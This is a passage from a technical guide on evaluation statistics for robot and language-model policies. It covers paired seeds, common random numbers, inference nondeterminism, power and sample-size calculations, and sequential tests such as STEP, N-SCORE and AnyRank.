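Suppose two policies each succeed with probability 0.9 on the easy half of the tasks and 0.1 on the hard half. Each outcome has a variance of 0.25, so the difference between unrelated rollouts has a variance of 0.50. Using the same tasks adds a covariance of 0.16 and lowers the variance of the difference to 0.18. Sharing sampling noise as well could add at most 0.09 more covariance. At that maximum, the variance of the difference would be zero, because the two policies would succeed and fail on the same rollouts.

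When both conditions use the same seeds, the analysis has to keep the pairs together, because computing a separate error bar for each condition loses the benefit of pairing. *CriticHack* (2026), which optimizes a robot's diffusion policy against different learned rewards, keeps the evaluation seeds paired in a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by randomly redrawing the data many times. Each redraw picks the training runs separately for each reward but uses the same selection of the 512 evaluation seeds for every reward.

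### How much shared questions help

Most comparisons of language models share the questions but not the sampling noise. This is also the case that Wang analyses, so the second covariance term is zero. The variance of the difference then splits into what Wang calls data noise and prediction noise:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i(p_{A,i}-p_{B,i})}_{\text{paired data noise}} + \underbrace{E_i\left[p_{A,i}(1-p_{A,i}) + p_{B,i}(1-p_{B,i})\right]}_{\text{paired prediction noise}}$$

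Paired data noise is small when the same questions are hard for both models. Paired prediction noise comes from sampling, and averaging $K$ answers per question divides it by $K$.

Wang's main example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Two such models, tested on separate problems, need a gap of $1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 4 \approx 11$ points for statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Pairing and averaging lower that threshold:

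| Design | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired and averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing alone helps as much as averaging alone because, in Wang's theoretical curve, half the variance comes from differences between problems and half from sampling. Pairing removes most of the variance between problems, while averaging removes the sampling variance. When an evaluator does both, the remaining noise comes from problems that suit one model better than the other. These thresholds somewhat overstate a test's ability to detect real differences, since a true difference of exactly 4 points would reach a 4-point threshold only about half the time.

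Wang measured these components across more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference was usually close to that of a single model's score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Readers can use this formula to quickly check published tables. On 500 tasks with a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 points, so a gap of less than about 4.4 points is not significant.

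Paired prediction noise was usually larger than paired data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. It was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on the software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In that case, averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error to about 0.24 of the prediction noise in a single answer. Wang instead averaged over five successive training checkpoints, which raised the ratio of the difference to its standard error from 1.7, just short of significance, to 3.5.

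As the previous section showed, running each task several times usually makes a single model's estimated score on new tasks only slightly more precise. Repeats can help far more in a paired comparison, where much of the variation in difficulty between tasks cancels.

Wang cautions that with enough averaging, even a consistent difference between 60% and 61% becomes statistically significant, so evaluators also need to decide how large a difference matters. Wang adds that the average may be the wrong measure. A model that is right 60% of the time on every true-or-false question and one that is right 90% of the time can both approach 100% by taking a majority vote over many answers. If a reliable checker is available, a model with a 10% chance on every problem will eventually solve them all with repeated attempts, while a model that always solves half and never solves the rest stays at 50%,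 despite its higher average.

Estimates of data noise also need the previous section's correction for leftover sampling noise. With five answers per MATH500 problem, Wang's uncorrected estimate had a typical error of about 70%, even with 2,000 problems. The correction reduced the error to an acceptable level.

All of Wang's data come from language models on tests with right or wrong answers, and the analysis does not adjust for groups of related questions. Wang suggests that data noise is low because the models learned from similar data by similar methods. Starting conditions that are hard for one robot policy may be easy for another with a different camera or gripper, in which case pairing would cancel less noise. Pairing on questions does not remove training luck. On one question-answering benchmark, models that differed only in their training seed showed statistically significant differences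 more often than chance would produce.

### Pairing whole training runs

A shared seed can also pair training runs. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, December 2025) tested this in a simulated economy where a government and 100 households learn by reinforcement learning. The two conditions differed in whether the government could pay a universal basic income. For each of three government objectives, Sharma trained both conditions with the same 22 seeds, making 44 runs per objective. The seed set the initial conditions, the economic shocks and the noise in learning.

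Across seeds, the outcomes of the two conditions were correlated at between 0.68 and 0.99. If both conditions have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by $1-\rho$, so $r$ paired runs estimate the difference as precisely as $r/(1-\rho)$ unpaired ones. The table gives the estimated effects of basic income when the government aimed for both high output and low inequality. The Gini index measures inequality from 0 to 1.

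| Outcome | Estimated effect | Paired 95% interval | Unpaired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth Gini | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income Gini | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Taxes as a share of output | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |
| Output per person (× 100,000) | −0.9 | −3.1 to 1.3 | −23.1 to 21.2 |

Both sets of intervals use the same 44 runs, but the unpaired ones ignore which runs shared a seed. For wealth inequality, pairing made the interval 4.6 times narrower. Getting an interval that narrow without pairing would take about 21 times as many runs. The interval for the effect on income inequality only just excludes zero. The weakest correlation, 0.68, was for wealth inequality when the government aimed only for output. In that case, pairing narrowed the interval for the effect by about 40%, but it still included zero.

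Sharma's explanation is that learning settles into one of a few tax regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that basic income makes only a small adjustment within it. The results for output support this: with the combined objective, adding basic income under the same seed changed output by a median of only 6% of the typical variation among seeds. The corresponding figures for wealth inequality were 50% to 70%, so the explanation fits output better than it fits inequality.

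Correlations this high may not hold in other comparisons. The study covers one simulator and one intervention, which added a single number to the government's actions. Two policies with different network architectures would get unrelated initial weights from the same seed. If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the estimated difference less precise than independent seeds would.

Sharma treats pairing as having no downside when the correlation is zero, which is nearly true with 22 seeds but not with three. A paired analysis of three seeds estimates the spread from only three differences, so its multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.3, compared with 2.8 for an unpaired analysis of the same six runs. With three seeds, pairing therefore narrows the interval only if the correlation exceeds about 0.58.

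### When equal noise no longer means equal circumstances

Shared sampling noise works best when a single draw determines the outcome. Suppose one policy succeeds when a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.5, and another succeeds when it is below 0.6. With separate random numbers, the variance of the difference between their outcomes is 0.49. With a shared number, the outcomes differ only when the number is between 0.5 and 0.6, and the variance drops to 0.09.

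A rollout draws many random numbers. Sharing a seed gives both conditions the same sequence of numbers, but doesn't guarantee that each number is used for the same purpose. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated epidemic. Adding a placebo vaccine should change nothing, but the program now draws an extra number for each recipient to check whether the vaccine protected them. Every later event then gets a different number, including who meets whom and how long each infection lasts. The average result of each scenario is still valid, but runs that share a seed are no longer matched pairs.

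Robot evaluations can run into the same problem. On Cowling's arm, for example, Diffusion Policy can make about twice as many random draws per rollout as π0.5. If each policy's evaluation uses one continuous random sequence for both the policy's draws and the object placement, even the starts will differ between the two policies from the second rollout onwards. Evaluators can prevent this by reseeding before every rollout, with separate generators for the start and the policy.

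Buffalo and colleagues go further and compute each random number from the seed and the name of its event, such as a meeting between two particular people at a particular time, so extra draws elsewhere don't change that number. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports that aligning the draws in disease models greatly reduced the number of simulations needed for some purposes.

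For a robot, the event could be the seventh decision in a rollout. But by then one policy may have the gripper above the ball and the other may have it to one side, so the same random vector can lead to unrelated movements. Goyal's experiments showed that one disturbed action can make two runs diverge, even with the same random numbers. Two different networks may turn the same vector into different actions even at the first decision.

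Common random numbers are most useful for comparing small changes over short periods. *DC-Ada* (Alqithami, 2026) adjusts how robots in a simulated team process their sensor readings, and compares candidate adjustments in short rollouts with the same random numbers. The covariance between the candidates' results is positive as long as the adjustments are small and the robots follow similar paths. Tests with badly mismatched sensors suggested that the shared numbers were important to the method's gains on a mapping task.

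Language models can share sampling noise too. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) found that this reduces the number of samples needed to compare models on benchmarks. The gain probably fades as the texts get longer. For example, if two models with shared noise pick the same token 99% of the time, their texts will still be identical after 100 tokens in about 37% of cases, but almost never after 1,000. Texts with different wording can still both succeed or both fail, but a long agent rollout gives them many chances to diverge.

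Sharing noise can also change what a pairwise comparison measures, because the probability that one model's response beats the other's depends on how the responses are paired. The difference between two average scores depends only on how each model behaves on its own, so sharing noise affects only the precision of that estimate. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes in its account of the coupled-generation work that rankings from pairwise comparisons can change when models share noise.

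Sharing the environment's random draws between runs is often more practical. Sakib did this for a small language agent that handles customer requests in a simulated back office, where tools sometimes fail, limit the rate of requests or return outdated data. Each draw is tied to a particular tool, record and attempt, while the agent's token choices stay independent. With a 25% fault rate per call, these draws accounted for 33% to 38% of the variance in outcomes before training and 44% to 53% after. Sharing the faults between two rollouts of the same agent therefore removes roughly a third to a half of the variance of the difference between their outcomes. The reduction would probably be smaller for two different agents, because they may call different tools.

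Shared faults make an average success rate less precise, however, because the same good or bad luck affects every rollout. If the environment accounts for 35% of the variance, eight rollouts of one task with the same faults give only about as much precision as 2.3 rollouts with separate faults. An evaluator should therefore use the same faults for both conditions but draw new ones for each repeat.

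*CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) avoids the problem by sharing the actions as well. The benchmark tests how robot policies respond to a sudden change, such as a moved block or a shifted camera. The robot replays the recorded actions of an undisturbed run until the change occurs, so the circumstances are the same up to that point, and then the policy takes over again. This works only when the same policy produces both runs, because two different policies have no common actions to replay.

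### The argument for a single fixed seed

Some evaluators use one seed for everything. This makes the score reproducible, and any change in it must come from a change to the model or the code. Unlike lowering the temperature, fixing the seed doesn't change the expected score. But Wang calls the practice brittle because it removes noise only for exactly the same model, and a slightly different model produces different answers from the same random numbers.

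A repeatable score is still a single draw. The coding agent's scores in the worked example above had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, so two equally good agents of this kind would typically differ by about 2.1 points. With a fixed seed, every rerun would reproduce the same false gap. The chosen seed may suit one of the conditions, and the problem gets worse if an evaluator tries several seeds and reports the most favourable result.

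Averaging over ten seeds would reduce the typical false gap from 2.1 points to about 0.7, but it would take ten times as many rollouts. A list of seeds chosen in advance, such as the 512 in *CriticHack*, is as reproducible as a single seed. If developers keep tuning on the same list, though, they will tend to keep changes that happen to do well on those seeds, so a final test should use new ones.

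### What a seed does not control

Even with a fixed seed, a run often can't be repeated exactly. Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Rounding differences inside a language model are much smaller, but they can change which token is chosen when two candidates have almost the same probability.

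Horace He, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), shows that a language model's answer to one user can depend on how busy the server is. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums. Varying answers are usually not caused by the parallel parts of a graphics processor (GPU) finishing in an unpredictable order, though this is a common explanation. The operations a language model uses to generate text produce identical results when given identical inputs.

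He sent the same prompt, about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the model's operations added numbers in an order that did not depend on the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This change increased the time for a speed test from 26 seconds to 42, even after some optimization.

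Evaluators can cause the same effect by changing how many rollouts they run at once. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested models at temperature 0 in 12 configurations that varied the batch size and the number and type of GPUs. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's score on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9 points across the configurations, or almost three problems. With 32-bit numbers, the score did not vary. On MATH500, more than 90% of the same model's answers diverged in the 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format, which takes about twice the memory and time.

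Yuan and colleagues argue that low precision also adds noise when models sample at random, and that evaluators may need more runs to compensate, but their evidence for this is weaker. For two reasoning models in BF16, AIME scores averaged over 16 runs had standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.5 points across configurations, which fell to 0.4 and 0.9 with 64 runs. Ordinary sampling could produce similar spreads, about 1.4 points for 16 runs and 0.7 for 64 if the within-task variance is 0.10. Rounding seems to act here much like a change of seed, preventing exact repetition and shared sampling noise but adding little to the overall variance.

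Operations that are independent of batch size can still give different results on different kinds of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that makes them identical by restricting all arithmetic to one standardized operation. Hardware may also affect training. When Sakib repeated a training run with the same seed on another type of accelerator, its average validation success over the course of training was 0.902 instead of 0.852. The two training methods being compared differed by only 0.003 on average. A single repeat is not enough to attribute the change to hardware, but it shows that using the same seed does not by itself make runs comparable across machines.

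Simulators have hidden sources of variation too. When Pakdamansavoji restored a saved state in the CALVIN simulator, the restored state drifted by up to a centimetre, because the observations don't include all of the simulator's state. The benchmark therefore starts a fresh simulator process and replays every action from the beginning. Simulating many scenes in parallel can change the order in which numbers are added, and a different renderer can change the pixels that reach the policy. *CriticHack* uses the same renderer for all its main evaluations.

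Outside a simulator, seeds can't control most of the environment, including tool delays, changed replies and shifting daylight. Replaying a web service's recorded replies helps only while both agents make the same requests. On a real robot, the operator can repeat object placements and seed the policy's sampling, but can't reset friction or the camera's exact timing.

Evaluators can measure the randomness that remains after fixing the seed by running the same checkpoint twice under identical settings. In CALVIN-MAX, 283 of 293 such reruns matched the original exactly, and only three changed the outcome of any instruction.

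## How many rollouts a comparison needs, and when it may stop

Even with fixed seeds, every evaluation has some randomness, and only more rollouts can average it out. On real robots, researchers typically run only 10 to 60 rollouts per condition (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*), partly because someone has to reset the scene each time. The conclusions such a test can support depend on the size of the difference between conditions and on whether the evaluator chose the number of rollouts before seeing any results.

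### Intervals for one policy

The simple interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable in small samples. After ten successes in ten rollouts, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Clopper-Pearson and Wilson intervals avoid this problem.

The lower end of a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a 2.5% probability. The upper end is the rate at which a result at least as bad would have that probability. The method uses exact binomial probabilities, so the interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. The actual share is usually higher, so the interval is wider than necessary.

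The Wilson interval contains every rate $p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The Wilson interval still relies on a bell curve, but it computes the standard error from the candidate rate $p$ instead of the observed rate $\hat{p}$. Its coverage averages close to 95% but falls below that for some true rates. The table shows both intervals, in percent.

| Rollouts | Half succeed: Clopper-Pearson | Half succeed: Wilson | 90% succeed: Clopper-Pearson | 90% succeed: Wilson |
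|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.7–81.3 | 23.7–76.3 | 55.5–99.7 | 59.6–98.2 |
| 50 | 35.5–64.5 | 36.6–63.4 | 78.2–96.7 | 78.6–95.7 |
| 100 | 39.8–60.2 | 40.4–59.6 | 82.4–95.1 | 82.6–94.5 |
| 1,000 | 46.9–53.1 | 46.9–53.1 | 88.0–91.8 | 88.0–91.7 |

A policy that never fails in $n$ rollouts may still have a substantial failure rate. If that rate is $q$, the probability of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on $q$ of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is 26% after 10 perfect rollouts, 6% after 50 and 3% after 100.

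Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, use an uncommon lower bound on the success rate that is tighter than Clopper-Pearson. Successes come in whole numbers, so a bound based on the count alone cannot have exactly 95% coverage and has to overshoot. Their method removes the overshoot by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count. They applied it to a diffusion policy that pours ice from a red cup, in two scenes unlike those in its training. With another red object in view, the policy succeeded in 4 of 50 rollouts, and the bound was 3.5%. Without one, it succeeded in 38 of 50, and the bound was 64.1%. One-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds would be 2.8% and 64.0%, so the gain is small here. Because of the random number, two laboratories with identical data could also report slightly different bounds.

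In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks, Yang, Dagli and colleagues ran ten rollouts per task. They estimate that this leaves a single task's success rate uncertain by about ±30 percentage points when the rate is near 50% and ±19 when it is near 90%, so they compare policies on averages over many tasks. For claims about individual tasks, or differences of less than 10 points, they recommend at least 100 rollouts per task. A hundred rollouts is reasonable for estimating one policy's success rate, which will be uncertain by about ±10 points, but too few to detect a small difference between two policies.

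### How many rollouts detect a difference

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a stated size. With $n$ rollouts per policy, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single rollout. A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ standard errors. A true gap of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because observed gaps scatter around the true one. To pass 80% of the time, the true gap $\Delta$ has to be another $z_\beta = 0.84$ standard errors larger. Solving for $n$ gives

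$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Near a success rate of 50%, the variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, so detecting a 10-point difference requires about 390 rollouts per policy, and detecting a 20-point difference requires about 100. Near 90%, the variance is only 0.09, and detecting a 10-point difference requires about 140 rollouts per policy. With 100 rollouts per policy and success rates near 50%, a test would detect a real 10-point difference only 29% of the time.

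Small tests also exaggerate the differences they do detect. With 20 rollouts per policy and success rates near 50%, the observed gap has to exceed about 31 points to be significant. If the true difference is 10 points, about one comparison in ten reaches significance, and the observed gap is then at least three times the true one. Rankings from small samples can also change easily. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions an evaluation in which the order of the language models changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500. With 36 separate samples per model and success rates near 50%, the true difference must be about 33 points for 80% power.

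The same formula applies to training seeds, with one score per checkpoint in place of one outcome per rollout. If checkpoint scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 2-point gain from a new training recipe takes $15.7 \times 25/4 \approx 100$ seeds for each recipe. That standard deviation must include the noise from testing. If the true success rates alone have a standard deviation of 5 points and each checkpoint gets 100 rollouts near 50% success, testing doubles the variance, so each recipe needs about 200 seeds.

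With five seeds per recipe and a standard deviation of 5 points, the smallest gain a comparison can detect with 80% power is about 10 points. This is slightly more than the formula gives, because the evaluator must also estimate the standard deviation from those few seeds. Samples this small can also push a test's false-positive rate away from its nominal 5%.

### What pairing saves

In a paired comparison, the difference in outcome at each start is 1 if only the new policy succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they agree. A pair in which one policy succeeds and the other fails is discordant. If $d$ is the share of discordant pairs, the variance of the difference is $d - \Delta^2$, or roughly $d$ when the gain is small. With $m$ pairs, the smallest difference that the comparison detects with 80% power is therefore about

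$$\Delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{d/m}.$$

If outcomes differ in 30% of pairs, the smallest difference the comparison can reliably detect is 19 percentage points with 64 pairs and 14 points with 128. With separate starts and success rates near 50%, it would be 25 and 17 points.

| True difference | Separate starts: rollouts per policy | Shared starts: pairs at 30% discordance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 | 59 |
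| 10 points | 390 | 240 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 940 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 5,900 |

If two policies with success rates near 50% succeeded independently, about half the pairs would be discordant, and pairing would save no rollouts. The number of rollouts needed therefore depends heavily on the discordant share, which has to be estimated from a pilot or from repeat tests of an unchanged policy.

### Tests for a finished comparison

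A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the two policies are equally good. McNemar's test is the standard method for paired outcomes. It ignores pairs in which both policies have the same outcome, because those pairs contain no information about which policy is better. If the policies are equally good, each remaining (discordant) pair is equally likely to favour either one.

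Suppose 19 of 64 pairs are discordant, with 14 favouring the new policy and 5 the old. The exact test computes the probability of a split at least this uneven in 19 fair coin tosses, which is 6.4% and so not significant at the 5% level. A 15–4 split would be significant, with a p-value of 1.9%. A common shortcut divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum and compares the result with 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. For the 14–5 split it gives $81/19 = 4.3$, which is significant, so the exact test is safer when there are few discordant pairs. With fewer than six discordant pairs, the exact test can never give a significant result, since even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 6.25%.

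When the two policies face separate starts, Barnard's test is a good choice for small samples. It assumes that both policies have the same unknown success rate, calculates the probability of a gap at least as extreme as the observed one for every possible value of that rate, and reports the largest probability. The better-known Fisher's test treats the total number of successes as fixed, which makes it more conservative than necessary.

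The p-value for Cowling's drop from seven successes in ten to two in ten depends on the test. Barnard's test gives 4.1% and Fisher's gives 7.0%. McNemar's exact test, which pairs trials that had the same placement, gives at least 6.25% however the outcomes match up. An evaluator who tried all three could pick the preferred answer, so the plan should specify the test. The example also stands out because the drop was so large, so all three p-values overstate the evidence.

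Repeated rollouts from the same start need a clustered interval. The evaluator averages each policy's outcomes at each start, subtracts one average from the other, and computes the interval from these differences. Suppose two policies run five times from each of ten placements, and the new one succeeds in 30 of 50 rollouts while the old one succeeds in 20 of 50. By placement, the new policy's gains in percentage points are 80, 60, 60, 40, 0, 0, 0, 0, −20 and −20. They average 20 and have a standard deviation of 36.5, so the standard error is $36.5/\sqrt{10} = 11.5$. The 95% multiplier for ten values is 2.26, which makes the interval 20 ± 26 points. Treating all the rollouts as independent would give 20 ± 19, a significant result, even though four placements account for the whole gain.

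### Why repeated checking produces false positives

All these tests assume that the evaluator fixed the sample size in advance. In practice, evaluators are tempted to look at the results after 20 rollouts, run 20 more if they are unclear, and stop once the difference is significant. This raises the false-positive rate, because a difference due to luck can cross the significance threshold at any look.

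Consider two equally good policies and two looks, one halfway through and one at the end. Each look alone has a 5% chance of a false positive. The looks overlap, because the second includes all the data from the first, so their results have a correlation of about 0.71. The chance that at least one of them is significant is 8.3%. It keeps growing with the number of equally spaced looks:

| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false positive |
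|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

These figures assume that the differences follow a bell curve. An evaluator who keeps testing as rollouts come in, with no limit on their number, would eventually find a significant difference between two identical policies. In simulations with success-or-failure outcomes, Snyder and colleagues ran Barnard's test after every new pair of rollouts and found that its false-positive rate exceeded the intended 5%. Dividing the 5% among all the tests fixes this but greatly reduces the power to detect real differences.

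### Sequential tests for success rates

STEP, the method that Snyder and colleagues developed, allows a look after every pair of rollouts and still keeps the false-positive rate at the chosen level. It works out all its stopping rules before the first rollout:

1. The evaluator chooses the false-positive rate, such as 5%, and the maximum number of rollouts per policy, such as 50.
2. STEP spreads the risk evenly. The total probability of a false claim may reach 0.1% after the first pair of rollouts, 0.2% after the second, and 5% only after the fiftieth.
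3. For every possible pair of success counts, a program calculates the probability that two equally good policies would arrive there without stopping earlier. It does this for about 100 possible values of their shared success rate.
4. The program marks as many of these counts as possible as stopping points, while keeping the total risk within the allowance for every shared rate.
5. It removes the sequences that would have stopped and repeats the calculation for the next pair.

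During the test, the evaluator only looks up the current counts. At some borderline counts, the rule stops with a probability between 0 and 1, which lets it use the full false-positive rate it is allowed.

The table shows STEP's results on real robots at a 5% error rate. In the first two tasks, a diffusion policy controlled two robot arms. The towel comparison was between an early and a later checkpoint, and the spill comparison was between unfamiliar and familiar objects. Octo and OpenVLA are open robot models from 2024.

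| Comparison | Observed success rates | Maximum rollouts per policy | Rollouts per policy at the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 500 | 23 |
| Cleaning up a spill | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Cleaning up a spill | 28% and 80% | 500 | 13 |
| Carrot on a plate, Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | Undecided |
| Carrot on a plate, Octo with more and fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | Undecided |

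Setting a high maximum number of rollouts adds only a few when the difference is large, but a small difference takes many rollouts to detect under any stopping rule. Snyder and colleagues estimate that even an ideal test, given the true success rates in advance, would need about 500 rollouts per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the differences in the carrot comparisons. The power formula above gives 490 per policy for success rates of 68% and 76%.

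In a simulated comparison of two versions of Octo on three tasks, STEP needed 392 rollouts per policy out of a planned 1,500. Two older sequential methods needed 554 and 578. The paper's headline saving of up to 32% compares 392 with 578, and both numbers come from a single sequence of outcomes. When the researchers generated 400 new sequences with the same success rates, STEP averaged 499 rollouts and the older methods averaged 606 and 672, so the typical saving was 18% to 26%.

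STEP requires binary outcomes, a maximum number of rollouts fixed in advance, and independent rollouts under stable conditions. It treats the two policies' outcomes as unrelated, so running both policies from the same starts adds no precision. In the towel task, the robot ran ten times from each of five chosen starts, which supports a claim about those starts more than one about towel positions in general. Any sequential test tends to stop when chance has widened the observed gap, so the gap at stopping overstates the true difference on average.

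### The extension to graded scores

Under binary scoring, a robot that clears three of four dishes and one that never moves both count as failures. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) therefore developed N-SCORE, a sequential test for any score between 0 and 1, including partial credit.

The test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each pair of rollouts, stakes a fraction $\xi$ of it on the new policy scoring higher. If the new policy scores $r_1$ and the old one $r_0$, the money $X$ becomes

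$$X_{\text{new}} = X\,\big(1 + \xi(r_1 - r_0)\big).$$

If the new policy is no better on average, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected amount of money never grows. By Ville's inequality, the probability that one unit ever grows to $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. For a 5% error rate, the evaluator stops and declares an improvement when one unit has grown to 20. With a stake of one half, each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the money by 1.5, so eight such pairs are enough if there are none in which only the old policy succeeds.

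N-SCORE adjusts the stake based on past results, which is allowed if the evaluator sets it before seeing the next pair. The limit holds after every pair, so the evaluator doesn't need to set a maximum number of pairs. The argument depends only on the average difference, so it also holds when both policies share a start. Shared starts also make the bets less erratic.

Ville's inequality limits the probability of declaring an improvement when there is none. The paper's theorem instead describes it as a limit on the probability that the policies are not really different, given that the test has declared an improvement. These probabilities can differ greatly. If one in ten attempted changes is a real improvement, a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate will detect eight real improvements per 100 changes and declare 4.5 false ones, so more than a third of the declared improvements will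 be false.

Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to existing trials of large behavior models, which are robot policies trained on many tasks. On five simulated tasks with a budget of 2,000 rollouts, N-SCORE with partial credit needed 598, while STEP with success or failure needed 1,280. On five real tasks with a budget of 500, N-SCORE needed 286 and STEP needed 376, and partial credit settled four of the comparisons while binary outcomes settled two. Most of the saving comes from partial credit, since an older betting method using the same scores needed 604 rollouts on the simulated tasks and 260 on the real ones. With binary outcomes, STEP is still faster, averaging 95 rollouts per policy in simulated comparisons against 118 for N-SCORE.

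A partial-credit score also measures something slightly different from success rate, because a policy can make more progress on average and still finish fewer tasks. The evaluator should set the scoring rules before the test, since changing them afterwards is another way to choose the result.

### Ranking several policies

Seven policies form 21 pairs, so testing each pair at a 5% error rate would very likely produce some false claims. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error among all the pairs, which leaves little for each one. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reassigns a settled pair's share to the pairs that remain.

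With three policies and a total error allowance of 10%, each of the three pairs might start with 3.3%. Once the evidence settles one pair, the other two get 5% each, and once it settles a second, the last pair gets the full 10%. This does not raise the overall error rate, because a correct first decision leaves its share free for the other pairs, and a wrong one already makes the ranking count as an error.

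AnyRank compares each pair of policies with N-SCORE, so the results can be checked after every rollout and used to choose which policy to test next. It prioritises policies in unsettled pairs with a large allowance. If A beats B and B beats C, it ranks A above C without further tests. The evaluator can stop at any time with a partial ranking, and the probability that any pair in that ranking is in the wrong order stays below the chosen limit.

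AnyRank compared seven policies on RoboArena, a crowd-sourced benchmark of real-robot tests. After 5,106 evaluations, it placed five policies above the other two but could not separate the five. RoboArena's own leaderboard method fits scores to people's preferences between pairs of policies and always gives a complete order. Several of the top five changed places in that order between 2,450 and 5,106 evaluations.

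Badithela and colleagues report that AnyRank needed up to 50% fewer hardware rollouts than Bonferroni when ranking four policies. In their synthetic tests, the savings were mostly smaller. With at most 500 rollouts per policy, AnyRank used 6% fewer for five policies, 13% for ten and 2% for twenty, though it also settled more pairs in the larger rankings. With at most 5,000 rollouts per policy, it used 37% fewer for ten policies.

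The evaluator can use earlier simulator results to help choose the initial allowances, as long as the allowances are fixed before the real test. Wrong guesses increase the number of rollouts needed but do not affect the error limit. In a towel-folding task, a video model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with real performance, but using them reduced the total only from 204 rollouts to 195.

AnyRank gives each direction of a comparison the pair's full allowance for false differences, because two different policies are very unlikely to be exactly equal. That reasoning fails for an unchanged-policy rerun, which tests the same checkpoint again as a placebo. For such a rerun, the evaluator should halve the allowance for each direction, or the rate of false differences could be twice as high as intended.

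### Using simulation to save real rollouts

Simulated rollouts are cheap but may be biased. SureSim, which Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) present in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measures the bias on a small set of paired trials and subtracts it. The evaluator runs $n$ scenes both in reality, with scores $Y_i$, and in simulation, with scores $f_i$, and another $N$ scenes in simulation only. The estimate of the real average is

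$$\hat{\mu} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i}_{\text{simulated average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction}}.$$

Suppose a policy averages 70% success over all the simulated scenes. On the paired scenes, it averages 67% in simulation and 55% in reality, so the correction is −12 points and the estimated real success rate is 70 − 12 = 58%. The correction cancels the simulator's bias on average, however large that bias is.

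The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the correction, so simulation helps only if $Y_i - f_i$ varies less than $Y_i$ alone. When real and simulated scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, which is less than $\sigma^2$ only if $\rho$ exceeds 0.5.

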